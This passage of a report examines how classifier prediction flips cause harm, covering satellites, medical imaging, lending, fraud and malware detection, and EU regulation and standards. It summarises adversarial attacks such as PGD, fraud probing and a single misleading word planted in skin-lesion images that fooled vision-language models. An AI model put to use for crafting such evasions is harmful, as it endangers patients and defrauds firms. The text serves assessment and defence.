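A program first condenses the measurements into histograms of how the friction changes. Two small neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, then look for anomalies C and D. Domain experts helped choose six perturbations that could affect the measurements:

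- Gaussian, uniform and Poisson noise, which are three kinds of random error
- a slow drift, as from an ageing sensor
- a change of scale across the whole series
- missing data, as after a communication problem

These changes affect the measurements, but the verifier, Marabou, could only analyse the networks that receive the histograms. Longuet and colleagues therefore applied each perturbation ten times, computed the ten histograms and recorded the lowest and highest value of each bar. Marabou then had to prove that the class stays the same for every histogram within these limits. This took three queries per case, one for each of the other classes.

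The local robustness rate for a class $X$, a perturbation $t$ and a strength $\varepsilon$ is

$$\frac{N_{lr}(X, t, \varepsilon)}{N_c(X)}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of correctly classified series and $N_{lr}$ is the number of those that Marabou proved robust. If 200 series of a class are correct and the proof succeeds for 150, the rate is 75%.

Drift had little effect on the rate, and for most classes the rate changed little even with up to half the data missing. Uniform noise did less damage than Gaussian noise of similar power, and Poisson noise did the most. This may be partly because Poisson noise is never negative, so it raises the readings on average as well as scattering them. Changing the scale by more than 2% caused many flips.

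Longuet and colleagues then merged the urgency levels and counted only flips between "anomaly" and "no anomaly". The results improved for every perturbation. The networks were now quite robust to changes of scale, so most of the earlier flips under those changes had only altered the urgency. The remaining flips were more often missed anomalies than false alarms. Strong Gaussian and Poisson noise made missed anomalies more likely, up to 100% for Poisson.

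That 100% is a worst-case figure, so it doesn't mean that a satellite with a noisy sensor would miss every fault. Some histograms within the limits may also be impossible to get from any real measurement. The limits can also be too narrow, because they come from only ten samples, and using 100 widened them by about 2%. A successful proof therefore covers the network for that range of histograms, but not the whole path from the sensor to the warning.

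Longuet and colleagues also looked for regions of histograms where the class is certain. They proved such regions for "no C" and for the lowest and highest urgency of C, but found none for medium urgency or for anomaly D. Grese and Pasareanu suggest using verified regions as guards while a system runs. On the satellite, a histogram outside these regions could trigger a second check on the ground.

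### Medical images

In medicine, concern about flips began with deliberate changes to inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, published in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) warned that a small, carefully designed change to an input could completely alter a medical system's output. In an earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained three classifiers, one each to recognise eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin. Attacks succeeded on all three, with and without full access to the network.

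Medical images are in some ways easier targets than road signs. Hospitals take them with standard positioning and exposure, so an attacker's change doesn't have to work across different angles and lighting. Many medical classifiers also start from the same few public networks, which helps an attacker who can't see the target classifier. Even specialists disagree on borderline cases, so an expert may not notice tampering. For a fraudster, altering an image slightly is also less risky than substituting another patient's, because retinas and X-rays are nearly as individual as fingerprints and a small change preserves the identifying features.

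The attacker's motive determines the direction of the flip. A clinic that wants an insurer to pay for a treatment needs the classifier to find a disease, so healthy patients may undergo unnecessary procedures. Someone who wants a drug to look effective in a trial needs the classifier to report that the disease is gone.

### Blur, noise and deliberate attacks

The contrast between accidental and deliberate changes is clearest in a malaria experiment by Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*. They used 27,558 images of single blood cells, half of them infected, and held back 15% for testing. They had compressed the main network to run on a small portable device:

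| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 97.9% |
| Strongest simulated blur | 98.2% |
| Attack computed on a different network | 81% |
| PGD, 20 steps, with access to the network | 0% |

The PGD attack, with an L∞ radius of 0.03 (roughly 8/255), reduced accuracy to 0%, so the network labelled every infected cell healthy and every healthy cell infected. With only two classes, this is much worse than guessing. A simpler, single-step attack had left the same network at 68% accuracy, which could have been mistaken for a partial defence.

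The blur result is reassuring for a clinic with a poor lens. It is weaker evidence of how the classifier would perform with a different microscope or staining method, because Hasan and colleagues blurred the images in software. The 0% result matters only if someone can alter the files between the camera and the classifier.

A blood sample contains many cells, so misclassifying one doesn't necessarily make the diagnosis wrong. Occasional random errors may hardly affect the overall result, but an attack that flips the classification of every cell defeats any method of combining the classifications. At 81% accuracy, the effect on patients depends on how many of the errors are missed parasites, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

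Accuracy drops similarly on other kinds of scan. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites experiments in which changes of 0.004, about one step on the 0–255 scale, reduced accuracy to 25.6% for CT, 23.9% for mammography and 6.4% for MRI. Hasan and colleagues cite a lung-scan classifier whose accuracy fell from 98.91% to 4% under PGD, with all the normal cases misclassified. For those patients, the danger is unnecessary follow-up and treatment rather than a missed disease.

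Some medical networks outline a suspicious area instead of choosing a class. *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* measured the overlap between a network's outline of a nodule and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match. An attack that imitates the natural speckle of ultrasound lowered the average overlap from 0.76 to 0.47. The share of nodule tissue that the network found fell from 76% to 52%, and the share of its outlined area that was nodule fell from 81% to 58%. The attack caused both missed tissue and false findings, which cannot be told apart from the overlap score alone.

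### A missed melanoma

Counting missed cancers separately from false alarms matters even when nobody has altered an image. In 2026, *AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested three vision-language models on 52 skin lesions with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, half of them melanomas. The models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 58% accurate because it recognised all the benign lesions, but it missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. Missing a melanoma can delay surgery until the cancer has spread.

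The researchers then added a single misleading word to the picture, to the file's hidden data, or to both. Accuracy fell to almost zero for all three models. The models' stated confidence did not fall, and their descriptions of the lesions remained largely intact, so a doctor would have had no warning from either. Repeating the question didn't help, because the models gave the same wrong answer 98% to 100% of the time. A robustness test limited to changes within a norm ball would not have covered a visible word added to the picture.

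A doctor who looks at the image might catch the mistake, but there is little evidence on how reliably doctors do this. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested one diagnostic model in 2021 and left open how altered images affect radiologists' own diagnoses. A doctor has less reason to distrust the classifier when the altered image looks plausible. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) investigates whether an attack can make a classifier fail while the result still looks like a plausible X-ray.

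### Harm outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a crash, a lost satellite or an injured patient outside an experiment. The Berkman Klein Center (2019) at Harvard wrote that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact in the wild, and the later work on cars, satellites and scans is still limited to tests and simulations. The tests on commercial cars come closest to real use, but their stop sign disappeared at 5 mph on a roof with no other traffic. Rampazzi remarked that striped fences can cause depth errors, which is a plausible hazard but not a recorded accident.

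The lack of known cases is more reassuring for roads than for hospitals, because a sticker stays on the sign, where investigators can find it after a crash. An altered scan looks normal, and if the hospital keeps only the altered file, nobody can compare it with the original. To find out whether flips cause harm, an operator has to store the original input, the assigned class and the action that followed.

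## Judging the harm of a flip in business systems

When a classifier misreads a stop sign or a scan, the driver or the patient is usually harmed. In business, the person being classified often gains from a flip: a borrower who would have been refused gets the loan, a thief's payment goes through, or a spammer's message reaches the inbox. These people can usually try again after a refusal, and they can learn from each answer what the classifier accepts.

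Even someone who submits inputs blindly will eventually find one of the classifier's mistakes, and someone who learns from each refusal needs fewer attempts. The harm therefore depends on how many attempts a person can make, which robust accuracy doesn't measure.

### Loan applications

Loan applicants supply much of a credit classifier's input. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested how well false entries could disguise borrowers who later failed to repay. The study used data on 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and trained three models to predict repayment: logistic regression (a linear classifier), a neural network, and a transformer adapted to tables.

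The attacks could alter only details that an applicant might misstate, such as income and existing debts. PGD could move each of these values by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second attack, DeepFool, looked for the smallest change that would cross the decision boundary, with no fixed limit. For comparison, the researchers also corrupted some entries at random. The table shows the share of defaulters that each model caught:

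| Model | Unaltered | PGD | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 75.8% | 65.0% | 56.2% | 73.7% |
| Neural network | 77.3% | 69.7% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| Transformer | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |

Under DeepFool, the transformer missed about 3,100 more defaulters in a test of roughly 62,600 applications. Its accuracy fell only from 82.4% to 77.4%, because most borrowers repay and the attack did not change their applications. Random corruption mainly hurt these good borrowers. The share of them that the transformer recognised fell from 84.0% to 80.8%, so it would have refused about 1,600 more of them a loan they could repay.

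PGD found flips that DeepFool missed, so the neural network's true figure is at most 69.7%. Its 75.1% under DeepFool is therefore not a sign of robustness.

A change of 0.1 in scaled income can also be a large sum. The highest income in the raw data is $8.7 million. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, but even with a maximum of $250,000, a change of 0.1 would be $25,000, or 39% of the median income of $64,000. A lender that asks for payslips would catch many such lies. The attacks also used the model's gradient, which an ordinary applicant doesn't have. The results therefore show the potential harm of false entries rather than their current harm.

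In the same experiment, after adversarial training against a single-step attack, the transformer caught 94.4% of defaulters who used that attack but only 68.4% of those who left their applications unaltered. A defaulter would have done better not to attack. The perturbation set includes the unaltered application, so the worst-case figure can't be above 68.4%. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts the data by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. A lender therefore can't count on catching 94.4% of defaulters who lie in a different way.

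### Card fraud

A thief with stolen cards can see whether a fraud detector accepts or blocks each payment, and can use the results to improve later attempts. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with a program that chose payment details such as the amount and adjusted its next choice after each result.

In the setting below, the program didn't know the past transactions of the customer or the shop, although the detector used both. The researchers compared a neural network with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On ordinary test data, the two caught nearly the same share of fraud, 81% and 82%. These are the shares of fraudulent payments that got through:

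| Detector | Imitating genuine payments, without learning | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 33% | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Random forest | 26% | 24% | 25% | 28% |

The averages include the early failures, so nearly all attempts after the first 300 got past the neural network. The program could learn hardly anything from the random forest. The random forest did worse when the program controlled every detail, letting through 15% of the first 300 payments and 75% of the first 4,000. On real card payments from 2013, with a quarter of the details fixed and half unknown, it let through 64% of 4,000 attempts, compared with 96% for the neural network. The ordinary test results alone would have given a buyer no reason to prefer the random forest.

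Like a spammer, the thief does not need to stay close to any original input, so a proof of local robustness around known frauds would cover few of the thief's options.

The simulation also favours the thief because the detector never changed during the attack and the program could make 4,000 attempts. But each blocked payment also blocks the card. The first 300 attempts would use up 60 cards against the neural network, where 80% succeed, and 228 against the random forest. The price of a stolen card therefore matters as much to the thief as the success rate.

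### Malware, spam and moderation

Some flips cause harm even though neither class is dangerous in itself. Gmail scans attachments in stages. A quick check looks for known malware, then a neural network called Magika helps identify the file type, and a scanner specialised in that type examines the file. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs and may miss malware in it.

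Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested this weakness on seven common file formats. They fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing at most 13 bytes, none of which affected how the file worked. They had full access to the network because Google had published the version that Gmail used.

With Google's permission, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to one of their own accounts, and it arrived. They had to get it past several other checks first, so the 90% measures only one component, not the share of malware that would reach an inbox.

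Keeping the weights secret gave only partial protection. When the attackers had only a retrained copy of the network, their success rate with ten changed bytes fell from 90% to 35%. It rose again when they trained several copies and looked for changes that worked against all of them. Google has since installed a stronger defence, against which an attacker with ample resources needs 50 changed bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

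A 20% success rate would still be useful to someone who can send many files. If the attempts were independent, ten files would give an 89% chance that at least one goes to the wrong scanner. Nasr and colleagues also point out that the number of changed bytes is a poor measure of harm. No one compares the file with its original, and malware with 1,000 changed bytes does the same damage as before.

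A spam filter's own output can help an attacker. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris describe how outsiders evaded a filter made by Proofpoint. The filter left enough information in the emails it processed for them to build a copy and practise on it. Other parts of Proofpoint's detection system remained intact, so the researchers consider the overall risk low. They are more concerned about a similar attack on the anti-virus product Cylance, which accepted malicious files after someone added text that it associated with harmless ones. Anyone could buy the product and study it at home, and the researchers see robust training as one of the few workable remedies.

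In content moderation, a user whose post is removed can edit it and post it again. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes how Facebook's spam detection makes this harder. Its first layers block attempts at scale, such as large numbers of test messages. Later layers combine machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is used mostly at the bottom, which few messages reach. The result depends on several layers and arrives after a delay, so a sender can't easily tell which change made the difference.

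This design denies the sender the quick answers that the card thief relied on, though this is not a measured success rate. Delay also has a drawback in moderation, since people may see a harmful post before the system removes it.

### Opposite answers for nearly identical customers

A flip can also harm a business when nobody is cheating. Suppose two people with almost the same income, debts and history apply for the same loan, and the classifier approves one and refuses the other. The lender may never find out whether either decision was wrong, because it can't observe whether the refused applicant would have repaid. It still has to justify both decisions, so the prediction change test is the appropriate one.

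*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) treats such a pair of loan applicants as a violation of *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. As with global robustness, no useful classifier can satisfy this principle for every possible pair when a quantity such as income varies continuously. Some near-identical applicants will therefore always get opposite decisions.

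A lender can make sure it is able to justify approving one applicant and refusing another who is almost identical. If it requires an income of £30,000, it will approve someone with £30,010 and refuse someone with £29,990. The refused applicant may find this harsh, but the rule is clear and applies to everyone. A neural network might instead refuse the applicant with £30,010 and approve the one with £29,990, even if their applications are otherwise the same. That is much harder to justify, even if the network is more accurate on average than the simple rule. The lender can check for this by slightly raising the income or lowering the debt in real applications and counting how often an approval turns into a refusal.

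Other changes should not affect the decision. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studies language models that decide how to resolve customer complaints. It defines arbitrariness as instability when the wording changes, the options are reordered, or the case is scored again. One of its measures is the probability that two versions of the same complaint, written in different styles, receive different decisions about money. A norm ball around the text would not capture this probability, but a firm can estimate it by rewriting some of its past complaints.

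### Disputes and repeatability

A customer who disputes a refusal will want to know what would have changed the answer. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) looks for the least effort that would get a rejected applicant approved:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathrm{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{where } x' \text{ is feasible and approved}$$

Here $x$ is the rejected application and $x'$ is a changed one. The paper uses the result to check whether one group has to make more effort than another. But the same calculation finds the smallest change that violates robustness. An honest applicant can use the result to choose which debt to pay off, and a dishonest one can use it to decide what to lie about, so a lender that explains its refusals more precisely gives more help to both.

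Explaining a rejection can also embarrass the lender. It is reasonable to tell applicants that they would have been approved with £2,000 less debt. But if they learn that they would have been approved by calling the loan "home improvement" instead of "other", they may complain and will probably apply again.

Auditors can test individual decisions in a similar way. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes neutralising details that hint at a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and measuring how the score changes. The auditor only needs to be able to query the model. Another kind of audit compares each person with the most similar people in the data. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that such an audit can itself be unstable, because a small change to someone's data may change who they are compared with. The audit's verdict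 can then change even if the classifier's decisions stay the same.

Either kind of audit assumes that the firm can reproduce the original decision. For an application near the decision boundary, the firm needs the exact input, the version of the network and the approval threshold in force at the time, not only the customer's file. If the firm has retrained the network since, the new version may approve an application that the old one refused, and the customer will reasonably ask which answer was right.

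Raff and colleagues suggest retraining a classifier regularly, for example every quarter, so that whatever an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. This is a common security measure, but each retraining also changes the answers for some honest customers. A firm can archive every version it has used so that it can reproduce past decisions, but it then has to explain why an unchanged application got a different answer in April than in March.

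### An invented loss estimate

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lender makes 100,000 decisions a year, and a check finds that 3,000 of them would flip within the chosen radius. Each flip costs £200 on average.

If typing errors and other chance changes reach 5% of the 3,000 decisions and flip them, the yearly loss is

$$3{,}000 \times 0.05 \times £200 = £30{,}000$$

If applicants can search for input changes that flip their decisions, the lender could lose up to 3,000 × £200 = £600,000. This maximum assumes that all 3,000 decisions flip. If 10% of those applicants search and half of them succeed, another 150 decisions flip and the lender loses £30,000 from searching. Searching also only benefits applicants whom the lender would otherwise refuse. If 1,000 of the 3,000 decisions are refusals that could become approvals, the maximum loss from searching is £200,000.

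The true loss from fraud could still exceed £600,000, because an applicant can tell a lie larger than the radius covers. The £200 average is also a weak point because it combines very different losses. Turning away a good customer might cost the lender £100 in lost profit, while lending to someone who never intended to repay could cost £10,000.

The estimate is most useful for comparing remedies. Suppose a more robust classifier would prevent all 3,000 possible flips but get one more decision in a hundred wrong. At £200 each, the 1,000 extra mistakes would cost £200,000, which is more than the £30,000 saved by preventing chance flips. The more robust classifier would be worth using only if more than 1,000 of the exposed decisions flipped each year.

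Raff and colleagues put this comparison into a general formula. Let $A$ be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that come from attackers, and $k$ the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Rearranging their equation gives the largest loss of accuracy $z$ at which a robust classifier still breaks even:

$$z = \frac{kpA}{1 - p + kp}$$

If an ordinary classifier is 95% accurate on normal inputs and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust classifier can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of that accuracy before it becomes the worse choice, assuming all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as other errors, the limit rises to 8.7 points. The formula assumes that every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds and that the robust one is as accurate on attacks as on normal inputs. The second assumption is very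 generous, since even the best CIFAR-10 model loses about 18 points under attack. The formula also leaves out the extra computation for robust training, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary training.

### What attackers do in practice

The value of $p$ is the hardest to find. In the first version of their paper, from December 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that real attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no evidence of an incident involving adversarial examples.

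The researchers also obtained data from a security company's deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that attackers use nothing else, because the sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about. Adversarial examples can make a classifier very confident in the wrong class, as with the panda, and a phishing page that did this would not have been among the 9,000.

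In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries, as most research does, ignores the time people spend on an attack.

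Surveys of practitioners are of limited help. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 people who work with machine learning. Organisations had more defences if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target. Nothing in the sample predicted which organisations had faced threats, so a firm can't conclude from its size or industry that it won't be attacked.

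*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) interviewed 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. If that is still common, the lack of reported incidents is partly due to poor detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection, but it cites earlier work and adds no new field data. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they could not yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

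Attackers have made money by fooling classifiers without making subtle changes to images. Raff and colleagues describe fraudsters in China who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to make convincing videos of other people. The videos passed a government tax office's face recognition, and the fraudsters obtained $77 million with false invoices.

### Is robustness a minor concern?

The tax fraud supports the view of Raff and colleagues that most companies don't need a robust classifier, because attackers have easier options. Malware writers can disguise their files with standard tools, and someone who wants to falsify a diagnosis can edit the medical record. A firm that makes its classifier robust to small input changes but doesn't prevent these easier attacks loses accuracy and gains little protection.

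The opposing argument is that automation makes adversarial attacks easier. In the Gmail study, Nasr and colleagues judged that fooling Magika was easier than writing malware that hides its behaviour from a specialised scanner. The card fraud program needed only a few hundred answers and no expertise in payments. Raff and colleagues accept the principle and expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest route into companies that improve only their ordinary security. They already count banks among the exceptions for which robustness should be a primary concern.

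Laboratory results may exaggerate how easy probing has become. Published papers report attacks on image classifiers with success rates above 95% using fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks on commercial cloud services and found them less effective than reported. It attributes the gap to several common mistakes in the research.

The risk depends heavily on how often an attacker can reuse a pattern that works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt costs £20 and that it takes 300 failed attempts to find such a pattern. The search costs £6,000, and each fraud after that costs £20. Someone planning ten frauds pays £620 for each, so a forged document for £500 is cheaper. Someone planning 1,000 pays only £26 for each. The availability of cheaper methods such as forgery is therefore a good reason not to worry about the occasional dishonest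 applicant, but it offers little reassurance where an organised group can repeat the same trick. Instant online loans and card payments are more exposed than mortgages, where a person reads the file and the applicant may get only one attempt a month.

A firm can look for such groups in its own records, for example by counting refused applications that are resubmitted with a slightly different income or purpose until one is approved. Raff and colleagues also recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions. If a sample of 1,000 decisions contains no attack, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For the invented lender, that could still mean up to about 300 attacks a year.

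## Deciding on deployment: law, standards and remedies

Someone who has estimated the harm of a flipped prediction still has to decide whether the classifier is stable enough to use. European Union law increasingly requires this decision but doesn't specify how much robustness is enough, so the supplier or buyer has to set the threshold and choose what to do if the classifier misses it.

### What Article 15 requires

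The EU's AI Act outlines ethical principles for AI and makes some of them binding for systems it classes as high-risk, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Article 15, the provision on robustness, requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

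Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, such as a dirty lens. The system must be as resilient to them as possible, and the provider (roughly, the company that puts it on the market) may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit the system's weaknesses, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. It names adversarial examples and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate".

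A supplier that has tested only for blur and random noise has therefore addressed paragraph 4 at most. Paragraph 5 describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, and it sets no limit on the size of the change. A false loan application written from scratch fits that description, but a proof of robustness within a small norm ball around genuine applications doesn't cover it.

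Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no distance, radius or minimum share of robust inputs. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to include the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity as well. A buyer can therefore insist on seeing robustness results, but the provider largely decides which perturbation set those results cover.

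### Which systems, and from when

In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets two dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, and for safety components of such products

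The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The provision has no rule on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, which matters to a lender that retrains its classifier every quarter.

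The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only assist users don't qualify. A runway classifier that helps pilots notice objects could qualify or not, depending on how its provider describes its purpose. Its flips are equally dangerous in both cases, so a buyer shouldn't judge a system's risk by its legal category.

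### Standards without a pass mark

Providers usually show compliance with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which give them a presumption of conformity. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards on a list of subjects that includes robustness, as its *General FAQ* explains. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the key standards should be available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

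The robustness standard will probably miss that date. DIN, the German standards body, dates its project for this part to 4 August 2026 in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, although some of the drafting may be older. Luxembourg's July list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), includes a published standard on quality management but no separate one on robustness among the major European projects. The cybersecurity standard is further along, and CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), has been out for comment since May.

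Assessors can use the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, describes a general procedure in which the assessor states a robustness goal, plans and runs tests, and compares the results with the goal. The second part covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, according to the scope in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. The assessor defines a region of inputs and a property that must hold there, then chooses a verifier suited to the network. A third part, on statistical methods, was still a draft in DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026). The series explains how to measure robustness, but users decide what level they require.

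The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines common terms for attacks in its report AI 100-2, revised in 2025. The report defines evasion as an attack on a model in use, unlike poisoning, which corrupts the training data. It divides evasion into white-box and black-box attacks, and divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees the model's scores or only its decision. These categories help a buyer state which attacks a test covered, but using the report is voluntary and it sets no threshold for robustness.

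### Aircraft, cars and medical devices

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, whose safety laws are in a separate section of Annex I. Regulators must take the high-risk requirements into account when they write future rules for those sectors. The 2026 amendment confirms this for civil aviation and moves machinery into the same section.

Aviation engineers are also writing a standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. Longuet and colleagues described it as ongoing work in 2025 and noted that it uses the term "stability" for local robustness. Aviation already has a target of roughly one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which applies to whole aircraft systems. An assessor can't tell whether a system meets that target from a statement such as "87% of images are provably robust". The assessor would also need to know how often each input change occurs in flight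 and how often the rest of the system fails to correct the resulting error.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, road vehicle manufacturers should derive safety requirements for AI components from the hazards of the vehicle. The specification doesn't set a single robust accuracy for all classifiers, and the same figure would make little sense for both a parking aid and an emergency brake.

Medical devices remain under the AI Act, so Article 15 will apply to high-risk ones from August 2028. The Commission may limit individual requirements where device law already gives equal protection. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 lists model evasion among the cybersecurity threats to AI-enabled devices. It also does not require a specific level of robust accuracy.

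### Writing an acceptance criterion

Since none of these documents sets a number for classifier robustness, the buyer or provider has to write one down before testing. Suppose an airport wants its baggage tractors to brake for people. A classifier labels each camera picture "person", "vehicle" or "clear". An acceptance criterion might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Part | Requirement |
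|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 from the airport's own cameras, 300 of them showing people |
| Perturbation set | All brightness shifts of up to 0.2 on a 0–1 scale, clipped as the camera would clip them |
| Method | Complete verifier, 1,000 seconds per query |
| Clean accuracy | At least 97% |
| All classes | At least 90% of images classified correctly and proved robust |
| "Person" read as "clear" | Possible for at most 2% of images showing people |
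| Undecided images | Count as failures |

The two robustness limits can be written as

$$\frac{P}{N} \ge s \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{V_{ab} + U_{ab}}{N_a} \le d_{ab}$$

Here $P$ is the number of the $N$ test images that the verifier proves are classified correctly under every change in the perturbation set, and $s$ is the required share. Of the $N_a$ images of class $a$, $V_{ab}$ are classified as $b$, either unchanged or after some allowed change, and for $U_{ab}$ the verifier's result is inconclusive. The limit $d_{ab}$ should be stricter when mistaking $a$ for $b$ can do more harm.

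Suppose the verifier proves 902 of the 1,000 images robust, which meets the 90% requirement. Among the 300 images of people, it finds four that can flip to "clear" and leaves five undecided. The classifier passes with a failure rate of 1.3% if the undecided images are ignored, but fails with a rate of 3% if they count as failures. If the airport hasn't chosen a rule in advance, the supplier will prefer the first. It is fairer to count undecided images as failures and let the supplier pay for more computing time. If the longer run proves that four of the five cannot flip to "clear", the rate drops to 1.7% and the classifier passes.

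The airport also has to decide whether the 2% limit applies to the test images or to people in general. Five failures among 300 images are compatible with a true rate as high as about 3.5% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the airport would need 299 test images with no failures, or 473 with one. The images must also be reasonably independent, so 300 frames from the same video don't count as 300 tests.

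If the network is too large for a verifier, the criterion can instead require that attacks fail on a given share of inputs. It should then specify the attacks and their settings, and require a higher share than it would for a proof, because an attack can miss violations. With either method, the airport should keep some test images from the supplier. Otherwise, a supplier that retrains the classifier after every failed check will fit it to the test images.

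The satellite study by Longuet and colleagues is a useful model for such a criterion, with its expert-chosen perturbations and separate count of missed anomalies. The researchers compared the strengths of different perturbations by their signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{power of the signal}}{\text{power of the change}}$$

The researchers tested changes of scale up to 20 decibels, where the change has 1% of the signal's power, and other changes up to 35 decibels, where it has about 0.03%. They chose these limits because the classifier always failed beyond them. That is sensible for finding a network's weaknesses, but an acceptance test should take its limits from the noise and drift expected in orbit, even if every candidate then fails.

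### After a failed check: a narrower use

The least technical remedy is to use the classifier only in the conditions where it passed its tests. A tractor's classifier that fails in low light can be used by day, and one that fails when the lens is wet can be turned off when it rains. The system then does less work. The operator also needs a reliable way, such as a light meter, to tell when conditions are outside the permitted range, because the classifier may give wrong outputs with high confidence there.

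Sometimes the operator can prevent a perturbation instead of making the network withstand it. The malaria classifier with 0% accuracy under PGD was vulnerable only to someone who could edit its image files. If the microscope camera signs each file cryptographically and the classifier rejects files without a valid signature, an attacker can no longer get an altered file classified. This requires some engineering and key management but doesn't reduce accuracy. Signing doesn't help against changes made before the camera takes the picture, such as stickers, or against a compromised camera.

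### Refusing to answer

A classifier can also pass doubtful inputs to a person or a slower system. Doing so whenever its confidence is low catches many borderline cases but misses confident mistakes, such as the misclassified panda.

A stronger rule is to check each input as it arrives and accept the network's answer only if it gives the same class to everything within ε of that input. If someone altered the input by at most ε, the original also lies within this region, so the network would have given it the same class. The answer can still be wrong if the network misclassifies the original.

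The number of inputs this rule refuses depends on the perturbation set. For the runway classifier, it would refuse about 2% of correctly classified images if the set contains brightness shifts of up to 0.1, but 79% if it contains noise of up to 0.05, which would make the classifier nearly useless. The proofs also took more than a minute each on average, far too long for a moving aircraft.

Regions verified in advance, like those Longuet and colleagues found for anomaly C, avoid this delay because the satellite would only have to check whether a histogram meets a few simple conditions. Their regions left out 1.3% of the histograms without anomaly C and 11% of those with its mildest form, but none with its most urgent form. The researchers fitted the conditions to the same data, so the regions could leave out a larger share of new measurements. Where they found no region, as for anomaly D,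 every case would need a second check.

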